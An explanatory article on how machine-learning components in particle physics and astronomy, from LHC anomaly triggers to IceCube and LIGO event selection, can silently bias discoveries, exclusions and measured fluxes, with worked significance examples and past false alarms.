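# How Machine Learning Can Introduce Silent Errors into Large Physics and Astronomy Collaborations

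## From detector signals to a claimed result

Large experiments in particle physics and astronomy record far more data than people could inspect. The collaborations that run them, some with thousands of members, now leave much of the sorting and measuring to machine learning, which fits software to examples instead of relying on hand-written rules. Neural networks help choose which particle collisions to keep, reconstruct particles from detector signals, classify galaxies and estimate physical constants. These learned components can introduce silent errors, which change a scientific result without triggering any of the collaboration's routine checks. How much damage a silent error does depends on where it enters the path from raw data to published claim.

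### Four steps

Collider physics, gravitational-wave astronomy and cosmology differ in most respects, but they follow the same broad path from detector signals to a claimed result. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026) divides this path into four steps.

The work begins with data collection. At the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the ring at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, protons collide about 40 million times a second, and a real-time system called the trigger keeps data from a small share of those collisions. In a sky survey, the equivalent choices are which patch of sky to observe, at which wavelengths and for how long. Later analysis cannot recover anything the instrument did not record.

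The next step, summary, turns raw signals into observables, which are quantities with a physical meaning. A collider experiment stores the record of each collision as an event, and physicists use the electrical hits in each event to reconstruct the particles that caused them. Astronomers turn images into a catalogue of galaxies, each with a position, a shape and an estimated distance.

Physicists then use statistical modelling to work out what the observables should look like under each hypothesis. They call the events or objects they are looking for signal, and anything else that can be mistaken for them background. If the signal is a new particle that decays into two photons, the background is every ordinary collision that also yields two photons. There is usually no formula for the expected distributions, because a long chain of random processes lies between a theory and a detector reading.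 Physicists instead use a program that generates artificial collisions and simulates each step, including the detector's response. A detailed simulation takes 1 to 10 seconds per event, and a thorough analysis may need one to ten billion events, which would take roughly 30 to 3,000 years on a single processor. The long computing time is one reason physicists replace parts of the simulation with neural networks.

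Simulations also contain mistakes, so analysts check the background against real data in a control region, a part of the data where signal should be rare or absent. They count the events there and multiply by a ratio to predict the background in the region where they hope to find signal. According to *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013), physicists looking for a bump in a histogram in the 1960s already used the neighbouring bins, the "sidebands", to predict how many events the bump region would hold without a new particle.

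The last step is inference, the comparison of data with model that yields a discovery, a measured value or a limit.

### When an excess counts as a discovery

A search normally tests the hypothesis that the data contain only background. Its p-value is the probability, if that hypothesis is true, of getting data at least as extreme as those observed. *VERaiPHY* (Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues, 2026) warns against mistaking this for the probability that the hypothesis is true. Physicists usually convert the p-value into sigma, the number of standard deviations above the mean at which the upper tail of a bell curve has the same probability. Three sigma corresponds to a p-value of about 1 in 740, and five sigma to about 1 in 3.5 million.

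Particle physicists reserve the word "discovery" for results of at least five sigma, mainly because they look in so many places. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, trace the convention to a 1968 survey in which Arthur Rosenfeld estimated that his field produced at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. A four-sigma fluctuation has a probability of about 1 in 32,000, so chance alone should have produced several every year, but a five-sigma fluctuation only about once in 35 years.

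This is the look-elsewhere effect: the more places a search covers, the likelier a striking fluctuation somewhere. An analyst who scans a range of possible masses therefore reports two figures. The local significance treats the most striking mass as if someone had named it in advance, while the global significance allows for the whole scan. When ATLAS, one of the two big general-purpose experiments at the LHC, announced the Higgs boson in 2012, its local significance was 5.9 sigma and its global significance 5.1, a factor of roughly 100 in probability. For a scan over one unknown mass, the factor is approximately

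1 + N × √(π/2) × Z,

where Z is the local significance and N is roughly the number of independent places in the scan. In one published example N is 5.58. A local four-sigma bump in that search has to carry a factor of about 29, which brings it down to 3.1 sigma.

The standard for excluding a signal is much looser. Physicists require 95% confidence, or 1.645 sigma, and make no look-elsewhere correction because they test each candidate mass separately. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons defend the asymmetry by arguing that a false discovery redirects a whole field, whereas someone will eventually find a signal that an earlier experiment wrongly excluded. That is reasonable as long as somebody looks again, but a published exclusion gives physicists a reason not to.

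The five-sigma threshold gives only limited protection against errors other than chance. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) lists underestimated systematic uncertainties among the reasons for the threshold. Systematic uncertainties come from imperfect knowledge of the detector, the simulation or the theory. If one dominates a measurement and the team has underestimated it by a factor of two, an apparent four-sigma effect is really a two-sigma one. But *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) warns that an uncovered systematic error can produce a false discovery "with an arbitrarily high significance". A five-sigma result therefore makes chance an implausible explanation, but the result could still come from either new physics or a mistake.

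### A worked example

Suppose an analysis expects b = 100 background events, and a new particle would add s = 50. A count with an average of 100 varies by about √100 = 10 from chance alone, so 50 extra events stand out by five sigma. The figure of 100 is itself an estimate, however. If its fractional uncertainty is f, the uncertainty amounts to f × b events, and it combines with the chance variation as follows:

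Z = s / √(b + (f b)²)

Canonero and Cowan (2026), in *Discovery Sensitivity for a Counting Experiment with Background Uncertainty*, show that this common formula is the limit of a more exact one when the signal and the squared background uncertainty are both small compared with b. The example only roughly meets these conditions, and the more exact formula gives slightly lower numbers. They also show how large a control region each uncertainty implies if the background estimate comes only from a count there.

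| Background uncertainty f | Z, simple formula | Z, fuller formula | Events expected in the control region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 4.7 | unlimited |
| 10% | 3.5 | 3.2 | 100 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 2.0 | 25 |

A team that treats its background as exact when the actual uncertainty is 20% will therefore announce a discovery on evidence of about two sigma. More data would not turn this into a real discovery, because the signal, the background and the background uncertainty all grow in proportion. With f at 20%, the simple formula never gives more than 2.5 sigma.

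More data makes a hidden error in the background prediction look more like a real signal. If a larger sample has 10,000 predicted background events and no signal, and the prediction is 5% too low, the data will contain about 500 unexplained events. Chance variation is only about 100 events, so the excess will have an apparent significance of five sigma. A larger control region does not help if the error is in the ratio used to convert its count into a prediction for the signal region, because the extra events make only the count more precise.

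That is a false discovery, the claim of an effect that is not there. Overestimating the background can instead hide a real signal. Suppose the true background is again 100 events and the true signal is 50, but the team predicts a background of 150. It counts about 150 events, sees no excess and misses the signal. If it then tests the hypothesis of a 50-event signal, it expects 200 events in total. Its count is 3.5 sigma below that, well past the 1.645 sigma needed for exclusion, so it rules out a particle that exists. The plots would look normal because the data agree with the predicted background.

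### False alarms without machine learning

All of this can happen without a neural network. *Unknown Unknowns* (Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues, 2026) cites four well-known false alarms, none of them caused by machine learning.

In 2003 the LEPS collaboration in Japan reported a peak that it interpreted as a pentaquark, a particle made of four quarks and an antiquark. *Evidence for Narrow S=+1 Baryon Resonance in Photo-production from Neutron*, by Nakano, Ahn and colleagues, reports 36 events where 17.0 ± 2.8 were expected from background, and gives the significance as 19/√17 = 4.6 sigma. This calculation leaves out the ±2.8 uncertainty in the background. Including it in the formula above gives 3.8 sigma. The CLAS collaboration at Jefferson Laboratory in Virginia soon published a pentaquark peak at 5.2 sigma, then repeated the measurement with more than 30 times the data and found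 no peak. In *Search for the Θ+ pentaquark in the reaction γd → pK−K+n*, McKinnon, Hicks and colleagues used the new data to fix the shape of the background and recalculated the old significance as 3.1 sigma. They blamed "a significant under-estimate of the background".

The LEPS peak itself was never explained as clearly. The group later reported a 5.1 sigma signal from a deuterium target, and *Twenty years of Θ+* (2024) points out that LEPS covered angles below 20 degrees and CLAS covered angles above that, so the two experiments did not measure quite the same thing. *Hadron photoproduction experiments in LEPS2* (2026) still lists a decisive search among the successor experiment's plans. The most likely explanation for the peak seems to be that the analysis underestimated the background, perhaps combined with a chance fluctuation.

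The 2015 diphoton excess was mostly chance. ATLAS saw a surplus of photon pairs at a mass near 750 GeV (giga-electronvolts, about 800 times the mass of a proton). In *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV*, the ATLAS Collaboration (2016) reported a significance of 3.9 sigma locally and 2.1 sigma globally. CMS, the other general-purpose LHC experiment, had a weaker surplus at about the same mass. Chance produces a global excess of at least 2.1 sigma about once in 56 tries, and nothing significant appeared in the 2016 data, a sample nearly four times as large. The significance also depended on the background model. In *The Significance of the 750 GeV Fluctuation in the ATLAS Run 2*, Davis, Fairbairn and colleagues (2016) replaced the smooth curve that ATLAS had fitted to the background with a more flexible one, and the local significance dropped from 3.9 to 2 sigma before any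 new data arrived.

In 2011 the OPERA experiment, under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, reported that neutrinos had travelled the 730 kilometres from CERN faster than light. The error came from equipment, a badly connected optical cable in the timing system that delayed a signal by 73 nanoseconds. *Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity* (2013) dates the fault to August 2008 and describes it as stable until the end of 2011. The first test with a specially prepared short-pulse beam changed the beam but kept the cable, so it had the same error. With the timing corrected, the 2012 run gave an arrival within 0.6 ± 0.4 (statistical) ± 3.0 (systematic) nanoseconds of light's.

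In 2014, researchers using BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, announced that they had found a twisting pattern in the polarisation of the oldest light in the Universe, and they attributed it to primordial gravitational waves. The pattern was real, but dust in our own galaxy, a background the analysis had modelled badly, produced most or all of the signal they had attributed to the waves. The brightness of dust changes with frequency differently from that of gravitational waves, so measurements at other frequencies can help separate the two. *A Joint Analysis of BICEP2/Keck Array and Planck Data* (2015) added such measurements from the Planck satellite and found strong evidence for dust and no significant evidence for the waves.

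### What machine learning changes

Cruz-Martinez and colleagues argue that physicists always work with wrong models, and that machine learning can expose some mismatches between simulation and data that older methods would miss. They also think it makes wrong models a more serious problem, probably because the errors are harder to trace. In each of the false alarms above, a person could isolate the suspected source of error: a smooth curve under a peak, a cable, or the frequency dependence of dust. A learned component may combine hundreds of inputs into a single number. Physicists compare simulation with data one or sometimes two variables at a time, and all of those plots can agree even if the simulation gets a correlation among ten variables wrong. The network can use that correlation even though nobody plots it.

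Training pushes a network to use whatever separates its examples. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich describe a classifier that picks up detector artefacts, such as a calibration that drifts together with the signal rate. They warn that an algorithm can also exploit quirks of the simulation, score well on simulated test events and fail unpredictably on real ones, and that standard validation may not catch the problem.

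The usual scores cannot show whether a classifier performs the same on real events as on simulated ones. They measure how well it separates signal from background, and developers normally compute them on simulated events because only simulation gives them the right answer for each event. Suppose a classifier lets through 1.0% of simulated background and 1.2% of real background. Its score would be excellent either way. But of 10,000 real background events, the team would expect 100 to pass and 120 would. In the worked example, a count of 150 events would then contain an excess of 30 instead of 50, and the significance would be 2.7 sigma instead of 5.

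## Which learned components can bias a result

An analyst or reviewer can start looking for such errors by listing every learned component between the detector and the published number, and asking what a mistake in each one would do. The list usually extends well beyond the team's own code, because the team also uses software from the rest of its collaboration. Giacalone (2026), in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*, reviewed one year of public results from the four large LHC experiments and found learned components at every stage before the analysis itself. CMS and ATLAS run neural networks in their triggers. LHCb, which specialises in particles containing heavy quarks, uses a learned correction for the energies of jets, the sprays of particles that quarks produce. ALICE, which specialises in collisions of heavy nuclei, fills part of its simulation with neural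 network output. A physicist who measures a single decay may depend on several such components without having trained any of them.

### Lost sensitivity or a shifted result

The classifier at the end of the last section biased the result only because the team took its background pass rate from simulation. If the team had measured that rate in real data, it would have expected 120 background events and reported the correct significance.

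The Particle Data Group, which compiles the standard reference work of particle physics, makes the same point in its review *Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025). The review considers a network trained on simulated examples to separate electrons from protons. If the simulation is wrong, the network may perform worse than it could have, but the systematic uncertainty comes from a mismatch between the data physicists use to characterise the network and the data they apply it to. They therefore calibrate classifiers on real events.

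Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich illustrate the harmless case with a jet tagger, a classifier that identifies what kind of particle started a jet. An analysis whose tagger keeps 60% of the signal instead of 80% needs more data to reach the same significance, but a discovery is still valid if the statistical model contains the correct 60%. If both taggers let through the same background, the analysis needs (80/60)², or about 1.8, times as much data, which the collaboration can collect by running for longer. But if the team believes that its tagger keeps 80% when it really keeps 60%, every signal rate the team measures will be 25% too low, however much data it collects, and it may exclude a particle that exists.

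Some networks have no pass rate to measure because their output goes straight into the result. The simplest example is a network that estimates energy. If a learned correction made all jet energies 2% too high, a 125 GeV Higgs boson decaying to two jets would appear at 127.5 GeV. More data would reduce the statistical uncertainty on the peak's position but would not correct the shift. Learned background models and simulated samples also feed directly into the result.

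So does a density ratio, which is how many times more probable an event is under one hypothesis than under another. Physicists can get it from a classifier. If the training set contains equal numbers of signal and background events and the output g lies between 0 and 1, the estimated ratio is

g / (1 − g).

An output of 0.9 therefore means a ratio of 9. If the correct output was 0.8, the ratio should have been 4. Physicists usually judge classifiers by the ROC curve, which plots the share of signal kept against the share of background kept as the threshold moves. The curve depends only on the order in which the network ranks events, so it would not reveal this mistake. A network can have the best possible curve and still get every ratio wrong. Such a network may be harmless when used to filter events but harmful when its output is used as a ratio, so the inventory has to record how the analysis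 uses each network.

### When a model may be wrong

Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich ask when a model may be "wrong", when physicists must quantify its uncertainty, and when they must be able to interpret it.

They accept a wrong model if it only wastes information, like the 60% tagger. They also accept an imperfect generative model, which produces artificial events, if the team corrects its output against real data not used in training and includes the remaining uncertainty in the result. Mistakes in exploration are acceptable too, since a scan that flags uninteresting events wastes some time. But the team must then test any hypothesis from the scan on fresh data or correct for the search, because the events that suggested a hypothesis will always seem to support it.

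The exceptions cause most of the trouble. A tagger's efficiency may depend on pileup, the number of collisions that overlap in one crossing of the beams. If that dependence differs between simulation and data, a single fixed correction will be wrong. Errors can also compound, as when a team trains a classifier on events from a flawed fast simulation. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich add that analysts often derive calibrations from fewer observables than the network uses. A correction measured as a function of jet energy can then be right on average but wrong for the unusual jets that a search selects. Measuring the efficiency in real data protects a result only to the extent that the measured events resemble those in the search.

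They separate uncertainty in the data, including detector effects, from uncertainty in the network caused by imperfect training. Every component has to propagate the first kind, called aleatoric uncertainty. The second kind, epistemic uncertainty, matters when the network forms part of the statistical model or replaces a physics simulation. By this rule, a learned background model needs an epistemic uncertainty, but a tagger with a measured efficiency does not.

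They want physicists to understand why an anomaly detector flagged an excess. They also want physicists to understand a trigger's overall strategy, since the trigger determines which collisions are recorded. They do not ask for an explanation of each decision by a validated tagger.

These questions are part of a wider effort called VERaiPHY (Validation & Evaluation for Robust AI in PHYsics). It grew out of a September 2024 meeting held by PHYSTAT, a series of workshops on statistics in particle physics that began at CERN in 2000. Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues recall that the question of how to relate powerful new learning methods to statistical tests kept coming up there. The initiative consists of ten review articles by early-career researchers, on topics ranging from training and uncertainty to generative models and hypothesis testing. It aims to set statistical standards for developing,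 evaluating and deploying machine learning in physics. These standards are advisory, and each collaboration still decides what its reviewers require.

### Time-shifted data in gravitational-wave searches

Gravitational-wave astronomers can measure their false-alarm rate without simulating any noise. The LIGO observatory has two detectors about 3,000 kilometres apart, at Hanford in Washington state and Livingston in Louisiana, and a gravitational wave reaches both within about 10 milliseconds. Astronomers shift one detector's record by more than that and run the whole search again, so any event that appears in both records must be an accident of noise. To get a candidate's false-alarm rate, they count the accidental events that score at least as high as the candidate and divide by the length of the shifted data. This method works whether the search computes its score with a neural network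 or a formula.

*A Search for Binary Black Hole Mergers in LIGO O1-O3 Data* (2025) estimated the false-alarm rate of a neural-network search by shifting the Hanford data 100 times in steps of 2 seconds. This produced about 100 years of artificial data, with 6,273 false events above the search's threshold score of 0.54. The highest score was 3.43, so noise produces a score that high roughly once a century. If the network were worse at rejecting noise, the shifted data would contain more high scores and the estimated false-alarm rate would rise.

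The protection has limits:

- **Length.** The team behind *AI-enabled gravitational-waves searches for binary neutron stars at optimal sensitivity* (2026) accumulated 10 years of shifted data and doubled its rates because it also runs a second search, for black holes. The lowest rate it can report is therefore one in five years. To go beyond its loudest false event, the 2025 black-hole search had to extrapolate with a fitted curve.
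- **Drift.** In *Searching for binary black hole mergers with deep learning* (2025), the distribution of the network's scores changed over time, so the team regularly collects a new background. An old one would give wrong rates.
- **Reused data.** A model may give unusually low scores to noise it has already seen in training, which would make a new candidate look too significant. *MADGRAV* (2026) avoids this by splitting the data in two and scoring each half with a model fitted only on the other.

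The time shifts also misalign any disturbance that reaches both detectors at once, so the method assumes that the detectors' noise is independent. *A Fast and Scalable Transformer Pipeline for Binary Black Hole Detection* (2026) tests this assumption by comparing about four years of background, made from 300 shifts of five days of data, with a separate five days of unshifted data. The two agreed within chance variation. But five days of data can directly check only the rates of noise events that occur every few days or more often, so the rates of rarer events still depend on the assumption.

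Time shifts don't measure how many mergers a network misses. Astronomers need that number to calculate how often black holes merge. They have to estimate it by adding simulated signals to real noise, so the result depends on the simulation.

### Neutrinos from the Galactic plane

IceCube, a neutrino observatory at the South Pole, has used a similar safeguard. Its 5,160 light sensors, frozen into a cubic kilometre of ice, detect the faint flashes that follow a neutrino's collision with an atom. They also detect a background of about 100 million muons, particles created when cosmic rays hit the atmosphere, for every neutrino from space.

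In *Observation of high-energy neutrinos from the Galactic plane* (2023), the IceCube Collaboration used neural networks to select events. Fast networks, taking about a millisecond per event, discarded most of the background, and larger ones refined the selection. This left 59,592 events from ten years of data, compared with 1,980 from seven years in an earlier analysis. The team estimated that 87% were neutrinos made in the atmosphere, 6% were muons and 7% were neutrinos from space. The search did not use these percentages, so an error in them could not create a false signal.

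The team estimated the background from the events themselves. At the Pole, the Earth's rotation carries each star around the sky at constant height, so a patch of dusty ice, or a network that favours one compass direction, affects all right ascensions (the sky's equivalent of longitude) almost equally over time. The team gave each event a random right ascension and kept its energy and declination (the equivalent of latitude). This removes any concentration along the Milky Way but preserves the effects of faults in the detector and the networks. By repeating the shuffle, the team measured how often background alone would look like a signal from the Galaxy.

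The analysis compared the real sky with three maps of the expected emission, derived from gamma-ray observations, and found significances of 4.71, 4.37 and 3.96 sigma. Multiplying the smallest p-value by three, to account for testing three maps, gave 4.48 sigma. The team had fixed its methods before looking at the events' reconstructed directions.

The measured flux does not have this protection. The fit to the first map attributed 748 events to the Galaxy. To convert that number into a flux, IceCube needs the effective area, which is the size of a perfect detector that would catch the same number of neutrinos. IceCube calculates this area from simulation, and known uncertainties in the ice and the sensors change it by about 10%. If the simulated area were 10% too large, the flux would come out about 9% too low, while the p-value would stay the same.

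Three years later the collaboration found a real error of this kind. *High-energy neutrino emission from the Milky Way* (2026) reports that the network used to reconstruct directions in 2023 had learned from an outdated model of the ice, which left out how ice crystals bend light differently along the glacier's flow. The reconstructed events clustered along the flow direction. Their angles above or below the horizon were also wrong, by up to about 6 degrees for the southern sky and 10 degrees for the northern, and the simulation in use at the time had not revealed this.

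With a corrected reconstruction, twelve years of data and two additional event samples, the significance of the detection rose to 5.7 sigma. The fitted strength of the second map's emission changed only slightly, from 0.55 to 0.53 of the predicted flux. The two analyses share most of their data, so the new result is not independent confirmation, but it suggests that the error reduced sensitivity without changing the total flux much.

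Finer measurements are more vulnerable to reconstruction errors. In *Measurement of the Neutrino Spectrum along the Galactic Plane with IceCube*, Abbasi, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) divided the plane into segments and fitted a flux and an energy spectrum for each, using the 2023 selection and reconstruction. They found about five times more flux per unit of sky in the inner Galaxy than in the outer. Errors in direction can place neutrinos in the wrong segment, and errors in energy can change a segment's fitted spectrum. Scrambling the data corrects neither kind of error. Abbasi and colleagues report that statistical uncertainty still dominates, at roughly 30% for the inner Galaxy's flux, but the accuracy of the simulation will matter more as the sample grows.

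### Learned detector simulation

When a network replaces the simulation, there is no scrambled sample to fall back on. ALICE already uses such a network in production. Slow neutrons hitting the enclosure of its main tracking detector produce low-energy electrons that spiral through the gas and clutter the record. Tracking the neutrons in Geant4, the standard program for simulating particles in matter, takes too long for routine use, so ALICE trained two networks against each other, one to generate the electrons and the other to score them against fully simulated ones. It adds the generated electrons to ordinary simulated collisions. According to Giacalone, this reproduces the amount of clutter in real events ten times faster.

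That comparison with real events is valuable because agreement with Geant4 alone would show only that the network copies Geant4, including its mistakes. But it covers only one property. If the network generated the right amount of clutter in the wrong pattern, the simulation could put the efficiency for finding a particle at 90% when it was really 88%. Every particle count corrected with that figure would then be about 2% too low.

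Correction factors can repair some errors in generated samples, but Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich warn that they may fail when the network leaves gaps or produces unphysical events in rarely populated regions. A correction only rescales the events that exist, so it cannot fill a gap where the network generates none. Generating more events does not help either, because it reduces the sample's statistical scatter without adding information beyond the training data and the assumptions built into the network.

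The table shows whether errors in each component of the inventory can reduce sensitivity or bias a result. "Recoverable" means that physicists could correct the result later from stored data if someone noticed the error.

| Learned component | Effect of an error | Recoverable? | Required check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Loses signal events | No | Compare with collisions recorded by an independent trigger |
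| Classifier, pass rates measured in real data | Costs sensitivity | Yes | Confirm that the measured events resemble those in the search |
| Classifier, pass rates taken from simulation | Shifts the signal and background estimates | Yes | Measure the rates in real data |
| Score in a gravitational-wave search | Misses signals | Yes | Time-shifted background, plus simulated signals in real noise |
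| Energy or direction estimate | Shifts masses, fluxes and spectra | Yes | Compare with known particles or calibration sources |
| Background model or density ratio | Creates or hides an excess | Yes | Test it in a control region and include its uncertainty in the fit |
| Generated detector simulation | Shifts efficiencies and predicted backgrounds | Yes | Compare with full simulation and independent real data, including rare cases |
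| Exploratory scan | Wastes effort, or inflates significance if the team reuses the data | Yes | Test the idea on fresh data |

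## Choosing which collisions to keep

The trigger is the only component in the table whose errors physicists cannot repair later, because the collisions it rejects leave no record. ATLAS and CMS both select events in two stages. The first, the Level-1 trigger, runs on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which are chips with reconfigurable circuits. At CMS it has 3.8 microseconds to decide whether to keep each crossing of the beams, and it cuts the rate from 40 million crossings a second to 100,000, according to *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025). The second stage, the High-Level Trigger, is software that reconstructs the surviving events in more detail and keeps a few thousand a second.

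The SMARTHEP Network's *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) explains that Level-1 algorithms rely on truncated or low-resolution inputs because the hardware usually cannot read out the whole detector for every crossing. A typical hand-written trigger is a threshold, such as "keep any event with a jet above 100 GeV". CMS runs 141 purpose-built Level-1 algorithms and keeps an event if any of them accepts it. If a new particle produced only events that fail all 141, CMS would discard nearly every example, and nothing in the stored data would look odd.

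### Three anomaly triggers

CMS and ATLAS have tried to narrow this gap with triggers that select unusual events of any kind. Most of these triggers use an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses an event into a few numbers, and the decoder is trained to rebuild the event from them. CMS trains its autoencoders on "zero bias" data, which it records at random crossings regardless of what happened in them. Nearly all of those crossings contain ordinary collisions, so the networks learn to compress ordinary collisions well but tend to do badly on anything else.

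AXOL1TL, the first of the two CMS triggers, runs near the end of Level-1, after the hardware has formed rough particle candidates. Quinnan (2024) lists its inputs as ten jets, four muons, four electrons or photons, and the missing transverse momentum, an imbalance that an invisible particle might cause. Each candidate comes with its momentum across the beam and two angles. AXOL1TL is a variational autoencoder, which means that its encoder describes an event by several bell curves, each with a mean μ and a width σ. Training penalises curves that stray from a mean of 0 and a width of 1, so ordinary events end up with means near zero. In its early versions the anomaly score was

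μ₁² + μ₂² + μ₃² + …

Computing this score requires only the encoder, so CMS could leave the decoder off the chip. This mattered because AXOL1TL has only 50 nanoseconds to process each event.

Giacalone reports that the fifth version, which CMS introduced in 2025, first passes the inputs through an extra network trained to produce features that vary between events without duplicating one another. The score is now the squared reconstruction error, Σ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)², where xᵢ is an input to the autoencoder and xᵢ′ is its rebuilt value. For most simulated test signals, the new version keeps more events than the fourth did at the same total rate.

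CICADA, the second CMS trigger, runs earlier, before the hardware has formed any particle candidates. Its input is a coarse picture of the energy deposited in 4,032 cells of the calorimeter, the part of the detector that measures energy. Its autoencoder is too large for the chip, so CMS uses it as a "teacher" to score a set of events, then trains a much smaller "student" network to predict those scores from the picture. Only the student runs in the trigger. This adds a possible source of error, because a student can match its teacher on common events but differ on rare ones, where the score matters most.

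ATLAS has a two-stage trigger called GELATO, with one network in each stage. The Level-1 network is the encoder of a variational autoencoder. It takes 44 numbers from 15 particle candidates and gives an answer within 25 nanoseconds (Sugizaki, 2025, *GELATO*). Events that pass go to an ordinary autoencoder in the High-Level Trigger, which uses 47 numbers from more accurately reconstructed candidates. ATLAS set targets of 500 events a second from the first stage and 10 a second from the second, counting only events that no other trigger would have kept.

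Accounts of when GELATO started differ because ATLAS switched it on in steps. In April and early May 2025, the collaboration only monitored how often the Level-1 network would have accepted an event. In mid-May it began recording about one of those events a second, and in mid-June it activated the second stage at about one event every ten seconds. Giacalone's review, from a May 2026 conference, still gives these rates as current. But Addepalli's June 2026 slides, *R&D Monte Carlo Sample Request towards a GELATO Analysis*, state that GELATO is running at its target rates this year. GELATO has been selecting events since May 2025, but apparently in useful numbers only since 2026.

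### What the anomaly triggers have recorded

CMS has published two very different totals for its anomaly triggers. *Should we look elsewhere for new physics?* gives over 700 million unique events, while the CMS Collaboration's technical note, *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026), gives more than four billion for 2024. Both are correct. The larger number counts every event the two triggers accepted, and the smaller one only those that no other Level-1 algorithm accepted. The CMS Collaboration's detailed counts for 2024 show how this works out at each threshold:

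| Trigger and threshold | Events accepted | Unique events | Unique share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXOL1TL, medium | 4,216 million | 738 million | 17% |
| AXOL1TL, tight | 2,617 million | 318 million | 12% |
| AXOL1TL, very tight | 948 million | 48 million | 5% |
| CICADA, medium | 12.5 million | 2.2 million | 17% |

The AXOL1TL rows should not be added together, because an event that passes a tight threshold also passes a looser one. The two medium rows add up to 4.2 billion events, of which 740 million are unique. Almost all of them come from AXOL1TL, which started taking data in May 2024, whereas CMS deployed CICADA only in October.

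Raising AXOL1TL's threshold lowers the share of its selected events that no other trigger keeps, because the hand-written triggers already keep most of the events it scores as most anomalous.

The 740 million unique events are the best argument for these triggers. Every trigger discards signals that its designers did not foresee, and hand-written ones do so systematically. *It's not a FAD* (2025) points out that the standard energy-based algorithms often throw away low-energy events that might be interesting. Anomaly triggers run alongside those algorithms. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026) reports that the anomaly triggers use less than 1% of the Level-1 rate. A faulty one therefore wastes a little capacity, but physicists still have all the events they would have had without it.

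Zipper (2024) notes that CMS gave AXOL1TL bandwidth mainly in its "scouting" streams, which record more events by storing less information about each one. Physicists cannot later redo the full reconstruction for an event that exists only in that reduced form. The unique events are not by themselves proof of new physics. In November 2026 CMS wrote that searches in the data were under way, and in June the GELATO team was still requesting simulated samples to design its first analysis.

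### How a trigger error stays hidden

The risk grows when a search uses these events to set a limit on a new particle. Physicists then need the trigger efficiency, the share of signal events that the trigger keeps. They cannot count the signal events it rejected, and they have no real examples of a hypothetical particle. They have to simulate signal events, run them through an emulator (a software copy of the trigger), and count how many it keeps. If this calculation does not match the trigger's real behavior, the result can be wrong even when the trigger works exactly as designed.

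Using simulated instead of recorded background can change how well a trigger appears to perform. The CMS Collaboration measured how well each trigger separates simulated signals from zero bias events, using both kinds of background. The measure is the probability that a random signal event gets a higher score than a random background event, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. One test signal, a SUEP, is a spray of many low-energy particles. For this signal, CICADA's probability is 0.66 with recorded background and 0.70 with simulated background, while AXOL1TL's is 0.65 and 0.63. For pairs of top quarks, which leave much more energy in the detector, the differences are 0.01 or less. The simulation thus seems least reliable for the soft, diffuse events that are also hardest to select with the hand-written triggers. The signal was simulated in both cases, so the comparison cannot show whether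 the simulated signal is right.

**Changing conditions.** Physicists train a trigger on data from one period and run it in another. The CMS note warns that changes in pileup or in the detector's response can alter the scores, so the networks need continuous monitoring and periodic retraining. ATLAS trained GELATO on 2024 data because the detector conditions that year were the closest available to those it expected in 2025. The second-stage network's training data also differ in another way from the data it runs on. It runs only on events that the first stage has accepted, but ATLAS had too few of those to train on and used an unbiased sample instead. Neither difference has to cause an error in the result if the simulation reproduces the conditions in which the trigger ran.

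**Differences between chip and emulator.** The chip does its arithmetic with fewer digits than the original network usually uses. According to Sugizaki, the GELATO firmware and the ATLAS simulation agree except when two candidates have equal momentum. The two versions may then order the candidates differently, which changes the network's inputs. This probably affects few events, but using the wrong version of an emulator could cause a larger error. If an analyst simulated a signal with version 5 of AXOL1TL and compared it with data that an earlier version had selected, the calculated efficiency would probably be too high, because the newer version keeps more of most signals. The emulator would run without any error message.

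Collisions with many energetic particles are rare, so a network trained on ordinary data tends to score them as anomalous. Clarke Hall and Konstantinidis (2025), in *DECADE*, studied the consequences with simulated ATLAS events and a simplified trigger system. It had two ordinary triggers, one for jets above 100 GeV and one for photons above 30 GeV, plus an autoencoder allowed to add 1,350 unique events a second. The autoencoder accepted events more often when the leading jet or photon had more momentum. The efficiency it added largely followed the pattern of the ordinary triggers, so it helped little with low-energy signals.

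Clarke Hall and Konstantinidis corrected this by replacing the single threshold with one that depends on the momenta x of the leading jet and photon. They accept an event if its score y exceeds Y(x), the value that a fixed fraction of background events exceeds at that x. An event with low-energy particles is then compared only with similar events. To add the same 1,350 unique events a second, the trigger had to accept 1,420 events with the correction and 1,620 without it. Its efficiency rose strongly for low-mass pairs of photons, most of all in events without jets, and fell slightly for energetic events with several jets. The study used cleaner inputs than a real Level-1 trigger has, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

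The CMS note reports the same preference for events with many particles, high total energy and large missing momentum. It also shows that the unique events extend below the energy thresholds of the existing triggers, so AXOL1TL and CICADA do more than duplicate those triggers. A trigger with low efficiency for soft signals misses most of them, and the problem is hard to notice because the trigger's rate and plots look normal. This leads to a false exclusion only if physicists treat an empty search as evidence against signals that the trigger would mostly have rejected.

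The LHC keeps the same beams colliding for several hours, and the beams lose protons throughout. In *Towards a Self-Driving Trigger at the LHC*, Emami, Tosciri and colleagues (2026) examined one long CMS run from 2016 with 1.99 million zero bias events. As the run went on, the number of overlapping collisions fell, and so did the total energy of the jets in each event. A trigger with a fixed threshold on that energy therefore accepts a shrinking share of ordinary events. It may also accept fewer signal events, since part of the energy in a signal event comes from overlapping collisions.

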